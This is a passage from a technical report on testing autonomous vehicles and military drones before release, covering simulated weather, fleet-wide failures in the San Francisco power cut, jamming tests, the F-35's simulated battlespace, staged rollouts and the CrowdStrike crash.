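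The case for synthetic lidar weather is weaker. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that physics-based models oversimplify variable weather and often get signal loss wrong. A uniform rain model, for example, omits the wheel spray that hangs behind other vehicles, in the taxi's line of sight. *WeatherGen* (2025) instead trains a network on real scans. Its output was significantly more realistic than that of older simulators when compared with real scans from dense fog, heavy snow and rain. But that comparison doesn't show whether a taxi would miss the same objects in the generated scans as in real ones.

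Generative world models can change lidar data in response to a written weather description. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) kept one motorway scene fixed and changed only the sentence about the weather. In sunshine, 58.7 per cent of laser beams produced a valid return. Rain reduced this to 43.4 per cent, mostly by removing points from the nearby road, while fog reduced it to 47.8 per cent and suppressed points beyond 50 metres. These patterns are plausible, since a wet road reflects light away from the car and fog hides distant objects. The amounts are less convincing. The model has evidently learned that bad weather reduces returns but not by how much, since drizzle and a hurricane both removed 18 to 19 per cent of them, compared with about 26 per cent for ordinary rain.

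Some systems have been tested only in simulated weather. *DenoiseCP-Net* cleans up lidar data shared between cars, and its developers tested it in simulated rain, snow and fog because no real dataset of shared lidar data in such weather existed. A network that learns to remove simulated raindrops might do much worse with real ones.

None of these comparisons covers radar. A company that relies on radar when its cameras and lidar fail would therefore have to make its own comparison of simulated and real radar in rain, preferably with the updated software running.

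### Several faults at once

Testers usually inject one fault at a time, partly because the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty kinds of fault form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Most of these combinations would be rare if faults occurred independently. If the camera and lidar were each unusable 1 per cent of the time, for example, both would be unusable at once only 0.01 per cent of the time.

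That calculation assumes that the two sensors fail independently. If heavy rain disables both and falls 0.5 per cent of the time, they fail together at least 50 times as often as calculated. Testers can therefore start from causes and ask what each would damage. A storm could bring poor visibility, standing water and dark traffic lights at once, so it makes sense to test those together before pairs of faults with no common cause.

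### What the untested conditions add

Even a small share of untested conditions can dominate the failure rate in service. If w is the share of driving in conditions that the simulator doesn't cover, and p is the failure rate in them:

field failure rate = (1 − w) × simulated failure rate + w × p

Suppose an update fails in 0.5 per cent of simulated trips, 10 per cent of real trips involve conditions the simulation does not cover, and the update fails in 30 per cent of those trips. The failure rate in the field is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.45 per cent, about seven times the simulated rate. If the developers removed every failure in simulation, the field rate would still be 3 per cent.

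Suppose the next update lowers the simulated rate from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent but raises p from 30 to 35 per cent. The harness reports a clear improvement, while the field rate rises to 3.77 per cent.

Engineers can estimate w from weather records, fleet logs and the frequency of power cuts. It is harder to estimate p, because it describes conditions nobody has simulated. If p could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the field rate in the first example could be anything from 0.45 to 10.45 per cent. More simulation of the covered conditions would barely narrow that range, but a few dozen track tests in the missing conditions would narrow it far more.

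The formula also assumes that the simulated rate is right for the conditions it covers. If simulated fog looks nothing like real fog, then fog belongs in w, even if the company has simulated a million foggy trips. New cities can raise w as well. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, by then in 15 American cities, kept encountering situations they had not been prepared for.

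A company can lower w by keeping its vehicles out of bad conditions. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. Five days later, Waymo stopped all service there ahead of further storms, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). Passengers lose their rides when a company does this, and it works only when the company has some warning, which it rarely has before a power cut.

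### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). The outage knocked out traffic lights and mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic lights before the fire. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published days later, explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes also request confirmation from a remote employee before going. Waymo had introduced these confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the fire, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

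The problem was that too many cars requested help at once. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that it saw no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours. At about 3 p.m. it began recalling cars because its own facilities had also lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual number, answers took longer, and some cars waited for them at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

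Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car needed outside help to continue. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car then drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car in the rest. The count includes cars caught in ordinary congestion as well as those stopped at dark signals.

According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked its way, and another car blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building. Firefighters had found a Waymo in their path at the substation at about 2.20 p.m., well before the surge in requests. The agency identified 42 incidents involving automated cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday, and thinks many more went unrecorded.

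Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. This had happened on a smaller scale in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

Accounts differ on why the cars stopped. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Waymo's filing attributes the stops to the surge in requests and doesn't mention lost connections. Both could have contributed, and a car that can't send its request would look the same to a bystander as one whose request is waiting in a queue.

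Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which tells its cars why the signals are dark and reduces their requests for confirmation. A sudden rise in these requests now triggers an internal alert, so staff can act earlier. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had also given hotline staff more training and now sorted problems by urgency. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or a date for increasing capacity.

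In TTNews' *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), Waymo's spokeswoman declined to say whether the company had ever simulated a power cut on this scale, although she said its world model could simulate "virtually any scene".

### Faults that hit the whole fleet

A test of one car at one unlit traffic signal would probably have passed. The car would have stopped, asked a remote employee for confirmation, received an answer within seconds and driven on. Repeating the test ten thousand times would have given the same result, because each run would have started with an employee free to answer.

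Suppose a company has 800 taxis driving in a blackout, and each reaches a dark signal after every 20 minutes of driving. Together they reach 40 signals a minute. Ten remote employees each take a minute to handle a request, so they can answer 10 a minute. If the taxis ask for help at 20 per cent of signals, 8 requests arrive each minute and usually wait only seconds. If darkness or confusing traffic raises that to 40 per cent, 16 requests arrive each minute at first and a queue builds up. It stops growing only when 300 taxis are standing still, because the other 500 then make 10 requests a minute. By then, each taxi that asks for help waits half an hour. The share of signals at which taxis ask for help has only doubled, and no taxi has a fault that a single-vehicle test could find.

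Waymo's spare capacity for remote assistance is hard to judge. The company told the March hearing that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for the whole fleet. If the fleet still had the roughly 2,500 cars reported in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), each assistant covered about 36 cars.

Ordinary reliability calculations hide the danger of many vehicles failing at once. If each of 800 taxis independently has a 1 per cent chance of being stuck at any moment, about 8 are stuck on average, and the chance that more than 20 are stuck is below 1 in 10,000. A city can cope with that. A shared cause can produce the same average by stopping all 800 taxis together 1 per cent of the time and none of them the rest of the time. The mixture formula gives the same failure rate in both cases, so a company also needs to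 estimate how many vehicles could fail together.

According to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stopped robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis, and clearing them may require moving certain cars first. Software and remote staff that treat each car separately might not find the right order. In a fault-injection test, "stop and wait" may therefore be safe for one taxi but unsafe for three hundred.

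To find such failures, engineers have to simulate many vehicles and everything they share, including remote staff, mobile networks, depots and road space. They can then enlarge the blackout step by step until the queue starts to grow. The model should also include batteries. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours.

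San Francisco wants operators to rehearse emergencies with public agencies, first in tabletop exercises and where necessary on the road, because simulation can't easily show whether a dispatcher will answer the phone. The city also wants the plans to grow with the fleet. The confirmation checks show why this matters, since they worked as a precaution for a small fleet but became a bottleneck for a large one without any change to the software.

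Waymo's remedy is also an update that needs fault injection. A blackout marker makes cars cross dark intersections with fewer checks, so engineers should test what happens when the marker is wrong or missing. For example, if power returns to one street while the marker stays on, the taxi still has to obey the working traffic light. If the mobile network fails before the marker reaches the taxi, the taxi has to handle the outage without it. An error in the marker would also reach every car in the region at once.

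## Testing for contested conditions: jamming, spoofing and adaptive opponents

Storms, worn sensors and power cuts happen whether or not a system copes well with them, so engineers can estimate how often each occurs and weight their tests accordingly. An opponent, however, chooses conditions that the system handles badly, and can choose new ones after an update. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, while spoofing imitates the signal, for example to make a satellite receiver compute the wrong position. A jammed drone has to estimate its position from its motion sensors, and the opponent decides when the jamming starts and stops.

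### Average and worst-case failure rates

Suppose an army tests an updated supply drone under 20 jamming profiles, each a different combination of frequency, strength and timing. The drone fails on 2 per cent of flights under 19 of them and on 80 per cent under the twentieth. The average is:

(19 × 2 + 1 × 80) / 20 = 5.9 per cent

This average would predict the failure rate in service if jamming arrived at random, with every profile equally likely. An opponent who knows about the twentieth profile will use it every time, and the drone will then fail on 80 per cent of flights. In general, if fⱼ is the failure rate under profile j and pⱼ is the probability of meeting that profile:

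average failure rate = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃ + …

worst-case failure rate = the largest fⱼ

The two measures can rank updates in opposite orders. Suppose the next update cuts the failure rate from 2 to 1 per cent under the 19 profiles but raises it from 80 to 90 per cent under the twentieth. The average falls to 5.45 per cent, which looks like an improvement, although an informed opponent can now bring down more drones. A different update might raise the rate to 6 per cent under the 19 profiles and cut it to 10 per cent under the twentieth. Its average of 6.2 per cent looks slightly worse than the original, but this update is far safer against the same opponent.

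A worst-case test needs limits on what the opponent can do. A powerful enough transmitter at close enough range can jam any radio link, so without limits every version has a worst-case failure rate of 100 per cent and the results can't be used to compare versions. Testers have to state how much power the opponent has, how near the jammers can get and what the opponent knows about the drone. These assumptions replace the probabilities pⱼ and are just as easy to get wrong.

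Opponents rarely know the best profile at the start, but they can find it by trial and error. Suppose they can jam 1,000 flights and first try each of the 20 profiles on five of them. About 6 of these 100 drones fail, most of them under the same profile. The opponents then use that profile on the other 900 flights and bring down about 720 more drones, for an overall failure rate of 73 per cent. If they could jam only 100 flights, the search would use up all of them, and the failure rate would stay near the average.

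The worst case therefore matters more for systems that an opponent faces often. According to Straight Arrow News' *Army wants drone testing to look more like Ukraine’s battlefield*, a US Army official estimated that Ukraine makes about 30,000 interceptor drones a month. If each flies once and an opponent learns the outcome of one flight in a hundred, the opponent gets 300 trials a month, enough to try 20 profiles five times each in about ten days.

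Testers can run the same kind of search in simulation before the opponent does. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues used on aircraft collision warnings, looks for the most probable failure. That is the wrong target here because being unusual doesn't make a jamming profile less dangerous. A better search keeps the probabilities for weather and sensor noise but lets the simulated opponent choose any action within its limits. It will also find failures caused by mistakes in the simulator, so engineers need to repeat the worst cases with real equipment.

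Operators can reduce the worst case by flying more than one version. Suppose version A fails on 80 per cent of flights under one profile and 10 per cent under another, while version B has the opposite weakness. If half the fleet flies each version and the opponent can't tell them apart, 45 per cent of flights fail under either profile. If the whole fleet flew one version, the opponent could choose the profile that makes 80 per cent fail. However, engineers have to test and maintain both versions.

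### Reproducing the radio environment

In the simplest jamming test, engineers switch off the simulated satellite position and watch what the autopilot does. This tests the response to a complete loss, but a jammed receiver may instead report positions that get gradually less accurate. More realistic tests have to reproduce the radio signals themselves.

| Method | What is real | What it leaves out |
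|---|---|---|
| Signal-level simulation | at most the flight software | faults of the real receiver, and reflections from terrain that nobody has modelled |
| Navigation-signal simulator | the satellite receiver, and often the flight computer | the antenna, and the way the airframe blocks signals |
| Channel emulator | the radios at both ends of a link | echoes and interference that engineers did not program |
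| Emitters on a test range | the aircraft, the terrain and the radio waves | enemy equipment whose details are secret, and large numbers of threats at once |
| Live trial against a jamming team | everything except the enemy | tactics the team has not thought of, and failures too rare to appear in a few flights |

A signal-level simulation computes the radio waves that reach the drone from each transmitter and passes them to a model of the receiver. It has to work out how strong the jamming is compared with the wanted signal. In open space, where signals weaken with the square of distance, the ratio is:

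J/S = (Pⱼ / Pₛ) × (dₛ / dⱼ)²

Pⱼ and Pₛ are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and dⱼ and dₛ are their distances from the drone. If both have the same power, and the operator is 8 kilometres from the drone and the jammer 2, the jamming arrives 16 times as strong as the operator's signal. A hill between the jammer and the drone could make the jamming arrive weaker than the operator's signal.

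Reflections are harder to model than hills. Many drones use radio links at 2.4 gigahertz, where the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres. If a reflected copy of the signal travels 6.25 centimetres further than an otherwise identical copy, the two cancel out. A drone can therefore lose part of its signal by moving a few centimetres. Predicting this would require a simulation to include the position of every wall and parked lorry to within a few centimetres. Engineers usually add random variation with realistic statistics instead, which reproduces how often the signal fades but not where.

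A navigation-signal simulator is a laboratory instrument that generates the signals a satellite receiver would pick up at any chosen place and time. Engineers can connect it to a drone's real receiver and run a closed-loop test:

1. A flight model computes where the simulated drone is.
2. The instrument generates the satellite signals for that place, with jamming or spoofing added, and sends them to the receiver through a cable.
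3. The receiver calculates a position, and the autopilot uses it to steer.
4. The flight model moves the drone according to the autopilot's commands.

In a spoofing test, the harness compares the drone's simulated true position with the position the autopilot has accepted. The false positions should sometimes jump and sometimes drift, because software that rejects an impossible jump may still accept a gradual error. Sending the false signals through a cable keeps them from reaching anyone else, but it also bypasses the antenna. Engineers can include the antenna by testing in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. The Pentagon's independent test office reports that testers used one at a US Navy base to check the security of the radio that identifies an F-35 fighter as friendly (DOT&E, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, fiscal year 2022).

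A channel emulator does a similar job for communication links. It sits between two real radios and weakens, delays and distorts the signals they exchange. It can repeat the same bad link exactly, so it is well suited to comparing an update with the old version.

On test ranges, emitters imitate enemy radars while real aircraft fly past. *QinetiQ boosts electronic warfare test and training capability* (2026), a company announcement in sUAS News, describes a mobile emitter for British ranges that can imitate early-warning and tracking radars. Schmidt (2024), then head of the Pentagon's test office, told a congressional committee that the US was introducing emitters that staff can move and reprogram as threats change. He also said that existing test infrastructure had "significantly limited" the assessment of a new electronic self-protection system for the F-15 fighter. Even with its large ranges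 and laboratories, the American military could not reproduce enough of the radio environment to test that system fully.

### One system in the laboratory and in the air

The American defence companies L3Harris and Shield AI have taken an autonomous system from hardware-in-the-loop simulation to live flight. L3Harris's part, DiSCO, combines radio readings from several drones into a shared picture of the threats around them. Shield AI's Hivemind software uses that picture to route the drones.

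L3Harris (2026) reported the simulation in March. DiSCO built the picture, and a drone controlled by Hivemind identified safe areas and manoeuvred to complete its mission. The set-up also included Green Wolf, an unmanned L3Harris aircraft with jamming and detection equipment. The company says the test environment "replicated real-world conditions" but doesn't explain how it produced the radio signals or which conditions it included.

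The live flight followed in July, with Hivemind running on board a Green Wolf and several drones carrying a compact electronic-warfare payload (L3Harris, 2026). According to the company, the drones detected and analysed threats they had no prior description of and shared the data through DiSCO. Hivemind then routed the drones behind them through a safe zone without human help. In March, the companies had planned to use real radio transmitters in their flight tests, but the July announcement doesn't describe the transmitters on the range.

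Both accounts come from the makers, and neither gives a number of runs, a failure rate or a comparison between simulation and flight. The flight shows that the system can work outside the laboratory, but it gives little idea of how often it would. If the announcement describes one success in one attempt, the true success rate could be as low as 5 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The companies could learn much more by placing the same transmitters in the same positions in both tests and comparing how accurately DiSCO located each threat, how long Hivemind took to change the route, and how often a "safe" zone was actually within a threat's reach. Wrongly marking a zone as safe would be especially dangerous because every drone that follows uses the same picture. Neither announcement mentions an independent team that changed its tactics in response to the drones, so the system's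 performance against an adaptive opponent is unknown.

### Finding somewhere to jam

Smaller companies have had trouble reaching the live-test stage. In June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that helps the military adopt commercial technology, held a four-day trial in Alaska. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*, reports that five companies tested drones and radio prototypes against simulated electronic-warfare systems designed to jam their navigation and control links. Most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory.

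The drones at first had trouble following their routes and tracking targets, partly because of jamming and partly because the technology was less mature than the organisers had expected. Several companies improved by the end of the trial, and DIU officials said they wanted to see whether engineers could correct a failure and return the next day. This tests the engineers well, but an overnight correction leaves almost no time to check whether it has broken something else.

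The companies lacked experience partly because jamming in the open is hard to arrange. It can disrupt other people's navigation and communication, so test organisers need approval under rules set by the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission. CBS News' *Army looking into using 2 U.S. ranges for testing* describes counter-drone training for soldiers in April 2026 that included no jamming, in part because of the domestic restrictions. DIU set up the Range Strike Group in 2025 to identify such obstacles and recommend ways round them.

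Access to ranges has improved since then. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered three national drone test sites within 90 days, according to Fox News. The Pentagon designated a Michigan training centre as a national range for drones (U.S. Army, *Michigan facility designated as DOW national test site for drones*). In June 2026, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll announced plans for at least two domestic ranges that would imitate the front line in Ukraine, including its electronic warfare (DefenseScoop, 2026).

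In August, the Army opened four domestic ranges to private companies and arranged access to another abroad. The U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* credits the Army's test command with leading the effort, so it is unclear how much DIU's work contributed. Driscoll said companies had waited 12 to 18 months for a range and promised them access within 30 days (Michigan Public's *Army opens Michigan test range to small companies* (2026)). The Army also promised "contested airspace" and "degraded signals" (Military Times' *Army opens test ranges to private industry* (2026)), but faster access doesn't guarantee permission to jam. A draft bill published in July by Rep. Jackson's office (2026) would require officials to identify legal and regulatory obstacles to tests that use satellite jamming and spoofing, which suggests that lawmakers still considered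 those obstacles a problem.

The Pentagon is buying drones quickly. DIU helps run a competition that tested 79 types of drone from 49 companies in Michigan in June 2026. The Pentagon had already ordered 30,000 drones and planned to order 60,000 more in September. The missions described in Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* include long-range strikes and close-quarters attacks, with no mention of jamming. If the competition ranks drones by average results, a drone with one severe weakness could still win a large order.

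### How long a test result stays valid

A year's delay matters because the opponent may have changed tactics by then. Officials cite Ukraine as the model for realistic testing, but armies have good reason to hide how long a jamming method or software version remains effective. The effect of a delay is still easy to calculate if we assume how quickly the opponent adapts.

Suppose the opponent introduces a new jamming method every 12 weeks. Each new method makes the supply drone fail on 80 per cent of flights until its developers release an update, and on 6 per cent afterwards. If the developers take r weeks to notice the change, write an update and test it, the average failure rate is:

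(r/12) × 80 + (1 − r/12) × 6 per cent

| Time to a tested update | Failure rate after the update | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 6% | 12% |
| 4 weeks | 6% | 31% |
| 8 weeks, with more thorough testing | 3% | 54% |

The developers in the last row halve the failure rate after the update, but their drones spend two-thirds of the time without protection. If the opponent keeps adapting at this pace, it would change methods at least four times while a company waited 12 to 18 months for a range. The case for more careful testing would be stronger against a slower opponent. It would also be stronger for updates that can endanger the drone's own side, because the calculation gives every failure the same weight.

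Engineers can save time and still check for side effects by simulating the full set of old scenarios on many computers overnight, then using their scarce range time to test against the new jamming method. They should keep the old jamming profiles in the set, since a later update can make an old method effective again and an opponent can return to it.

### The F-35's simulated battlespace

The most extensive public record of an attempt to validate a simulated battle concerns the F-35, a stealth fighter made by Lockheed Martin. *Joint Simulation Environment* (Smith, 2018), a presentation for the US Navy, explains that testers could not carry out a significant share of the required tests on open-air ranges, because the ranges lacked the newest enemy weapons and could not present enough threats at once. The Pentagon therefore built the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) at Patuxent River in Maryland,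 where cockpits connect to a digital model of the F-35, known as "F-35 In-A-Box", and to models of other aircraft, missiles and air defences.

A government team took over the project from Lockheed Martin in 2015 and expected to finish it in 2017. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for the 2021 fiscal year, the completion date then slipped by nearly a year each year. The team had underestimated the work needed to connect so many models and to show that the result was accurate enough.

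Engineers checked the simulation's accuracy against flight-test data, first for individual components and then for the whole system. They checked the whole system because models that are accurate separately can still interact wrongly. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) developed tools to compare the simulation with noisier measurements from real flights. These tools also covered sensor fusion, the software that combines readings from the aircraft's sensors.

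The Pentagon accredited the JSE "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, and test teams completed 64 trials there that month. Of these, 11 were missions against enemy aircraft, 22 were against cruise missiles and 31 combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. In its report for that fiscal year, DOT&E said the simulator still fell short of its requirements in 65 ways, including in its models of the F-35, the battlespace and the threats. The office examined how the testers would work around these shortfalls and decided that the tests would be adequate. By then the manufacturer had built more than 900 F-35s, according to Breaking Defense.

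The 64 simulated trials made up 42 per cent of the mission trials, and the other 89 took place in the open air. The test office later concluded that the JSE had made adequate testing of the F-35 possible by presenting dense threats that no open-air test could (DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report*). The office delivered its classified report on the aircraft in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March (DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, for the 2024 fiscal year). The public can't see how the aircraft performed. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained a redacted copy of the report with the overall conclusions blacked out (POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*).

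### An accredited copy of old software

The JSE has lagged behind changes to the aircraft's software. The model in the 2023 trials apparently represented a version that pilots had flown in open-air tests in 2018 and 2019, while operational units had been receiving a much later version since May 2022. The next model represents software version 30R08, which first flew in December 2021. In *F-35 Lightning II*, DOT&E expected formal accreditation of that model early in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. That would be about five years after the software's first flight.

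New F-35 software needs such testing. In the 2025 fiscal year, operational testers filed 17 deficiency reports against the 30R08 software, six of them in the most serious category. Many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which the test office took as a sign of inadequate regression testing. The developers had planned three iterations of 30R08 and needed at least thirteen.

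An earlier plan to replace some flight tests with more work in Lockheed Martin's laboratories and simulations had also failed. DOT&E found in 2021 that those facilities could not reproduce realistic flight conditions or the number and complexity of targets. It later blamed the slow delivery of new capabilities mostly on development processes and on laboratories and test aircraft that could not keep up with the planned pace.

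Funding limits the JSE as well. The office wants a new aircraft model for every major software release, but the programme planned to pay for only two more after 30R08. Without new models, the accredited simulator would gradually come to represent a version of the aircraft that is no longer flown.

### Checking a model of the enemy

Some tests are possible only in simulation. Nobody can put a rival's newest air defences on an American range, and a test against dozens of real missiles would kill pilots. A simulator can repeat the same battle with the old and new software. It also transmits nothing, so a rival can't record how the aircraft's radar and jammers behave.

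Engineers can compare their model of the F-35 with real F-35s, but they usually have no enemy radar to measure, so they rely on intelligence estimates. Range tests help show how the aircraft's sensors respond to physical signals, and Schmidt called data from instrumented live tests essential for validating the JSE. But if engineers build both the range emitter and the simulated radar from the same intelligence report, the two will match even where the report is wrong.

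Engineers can at least calculate how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the result. A radar's detection range R depends on its power P and on the target's radar cross-section σ, a measure of how strongly the target reflects radar waves:

R = k × (P × σ)^(1/4)

Other properties being equal, the power a radar needs to detect a jet rises with the fourth power of the distance. Suppose the simulated enemy radar detects the jet at 100 kilometres, and the jet releases its weapon undetected at 110. The real radar would need 1.1⁴, or 1.46, times the estimated power to detect the jet at that range. If the power estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, the simulated success is weak evidence that the attack would work. If the jet could release its weapon from 150 kilometres, the result would be much more convincing, because the radar would need about five times the estimated power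 to detect it.

The same calculation applies to errors about the tester's own aircraft. A jet that reflects 46 per cent more radar energy than its model does would also be detected at 110 kilometres. In the open-air trials, every F-35A sortie used an aircraft whose stealth condition did not meet the requirement, according to the test report that POGO obtained. The test office noted in its 2025 assessment that the military had not taken radar measurements of F-35s in flight since the initial tests. A simulator that models a perfectly maintained aircraft could therefore make an attack look safer than it is.

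Tactics are even harder to estimate than equipment. The JSE has cockpits for pilots who play the enemy and can improvise in ways that a script can't. But these pilots trained in the American military, and they fly simulated aircraft with the abilities that intelligence analysts have assigned to them. Testers can widen the range of opponents by giving the pilots different equipment in each trial and rewarding them for finding new ways to win. Captured equipment and combat recordings provide the best corrections to the enemy models, but by the time engineers have them, the opponent may have changed its equipment or tactics.

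## From a simulated pass to release on live systems

After an update has passed in simulation, on the onboard computer and on the track, reviewers decide whether it can be used in vehicles that carry the public. They compare the evidence with standards the company set beforehand, then release the update, release it with restrictions or send it back. Because every earlier test leaves gaps, careful companies also release updates in a way that limits the harm from undiscovered faults.

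### Waymo's twelve criteria

Favarò and colleagues describe the gate at Waymo, where reviewers judge each candidate release against twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What reviewers examine | Stated use of simulation or prediction |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | hazards from faults, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse | none |
| Cybersecurity | how easily an attacker could get in, and the harm that could follow | none |
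| Verification and validation | whether each written requirement has passed its checks | none |
| Collision avoidance testing | conflicts that other road users start | predicted performance |
| Predicted collision risk | crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers | simulated variants of real events |
| Impeded progress | improper stops, stranded cars and delays to others | predicted rates |
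| Rules of the road | test scores and the rate of violations | field data or simulated driving |
| Vulnerable road users | behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and scooter riders | results from the other criteria |
| High-severity assessment | situations likely to cause serious injury | predicted performance |
| Conservative severity estimates | known bugs, judged by their worst plausible result | bugs found in simulation or on the road |
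| Risk management | differences between intended and expected behaviour | observation or simulation |
| Field safety | live monitoring and the power to suspend service | none |

Simulation therefore matters most where reviewers must predict crashes and violations. To predict collision risk, staff combine data from real crashes and near misses with counterfactual simulations, which re-run an event with something changed. For collision avoidance, they compare the car with a benchmark, such as a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. They score scenarios in groups, so a better result in one scenario can offset a worse one in the same group. A group score could hide new failures that a paired regression test would reveal.

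The reviewers then judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the precautions. They weigh the twelve results together rather than calculating the risk as a single number, which Favarò and colleagues consider impossible at present for a system this complex. One failing indicator seldom determines the decision, although single events have blocked or restricted releases.

Each method has an owner inside the company who reports on the new release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can attach conditions, such as a limit on the fleet's total mileage, a smaller share of that mileage in a rainy city, or no driving in dense fog.

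Waymo wrote these criteria and applies them to itself. The team that documents the safety case is separate from the people who run the tests, and another reviewer checks for bias, but all of them are internal. Setting the targets before each evaluation makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result. However, the paper gives no numerical targets, and Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators still have to agree on them. Without those numbers, an outsider can follow the procedure but can't check whether a particular update deserved to pass.

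### Shadow running

In shadow running, a real car carries both the old and new versions of the software, but only the old one drives. Both receive the same live sensor readings. The car records what the new version would do without acting on it. Engineers then look for moments when the new version would have acted differently from the old one.

Shadow running tests the new perception network on real glare, dirt and rain, which simulators reproduce poorly. It can also reveal delays on the car's own computer, if that computer has enough capacity to run both versions. But it is an open-loop test, like log replay, because the old version's driving determines what the sensors pick up next. Engineers learn that the versions disagreed but not whether the new one's choice would have worked. They can simulate what would have happened next, but that result again depends on the simulator.

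Sorting the disagreements is also a lot of work. If 1,000 taxis each drive ten hours a day and the versions disagree once an hour in each taxi, engineers have 10,000 cases to sort each day. Most will be harmless differences in speed or position, so the company needs software to pick out the dangerous ones, and it can miss some.

### A few vehicles first

The next step is to let the update drive a few vehicles. The formula that RAND used for road miles also shows what a clean first stage proves. After n independent trips without a failure, it puts this upper limit on the failure rate p:

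p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 95 per cent confidence, 3,000 clean trips therefore show only that the update fails on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000. If one trip fails, the limit rises to about 1 in 630. The table assumes that each taxi makes 20 trips a day:

| Clean trips | Failure rate probably below | Time with 10 taxis | Time with 1,000 taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1.5 days | less than an hour of average service |
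| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 days | less than 4 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 150 days | 1.5 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 4 years | 15 days |

A small first stage usually finds common faults but often misses rare ones. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 trips has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 3,000. Once all 1,000 taxis have the update, the same fault would appear about twice a day. The company therefore has to keep watching for faults as it adds vehicles, for example from 10 to 50, then 250, then the whole fleet.

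The 3/n rule also assumes that the early trips resemble later ones. Ten taxis in a dry suburb in July provide little evidence about driving in rain, and they encounter few school buses. They are also too few to create the queue for remote help that stranded cars in the San Francisco power cut. Choosing the first vehicles at random across cities and hours helps make the early trips more representative. Comparing them with vehicles that still run the old version on the same days helps distinguish the effects of a storm from a fault in the update.

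### Halting and going back

Crashes are too rare to give early warning, so a company also needs to monitor more common events, such as hard braking. If the old version brakes hard on one trip in 100, engineers expect about 30 such trips in 3,000, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. An update that raises the rate by half would produce about 45, which is unlikely to be chance. But if an update causes a vehicle to fail to detect a rider, the vehicle won't brake, so hard braking can't be the only warning sign.

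An automatic halt stops the rollout when a measure crosses a limit engineers chose in advance. Engineers can set the halt to act on a single severe event but require stronger evidence for a less serious event such as hard braking. If the system checks every hour, the limit has to account for the repeated checks.

Halting the rollout protects vehicles that haven't received the update. Those that have received it need a rollback, a return to the previous version. Engineers usually keep both versions on the vehicle and switch between them while it is parked. A drone has to land first, and stopping every taxi where it is could block a city's streets. The old version must still work with the current map and settings. Engineers should test the rollback before release, including on a vehicle whose new software has crashed.

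### How a faulty CrowdStrike file passed its check

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. Microsoft estimated that the file crashed about 8.5 million computers. The crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks.

CrowdStrike explained the fault in a root-cause analysis that August. The file contained detection rules that used 21 inputs, but the Falcon program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it read memory outside its list and Windows crashed. The automated check passed the file because it was also built for 21 inputs. Earlier files had caused no trouble because their rules accepted any value for the last input, so Falcon never tried to read it.

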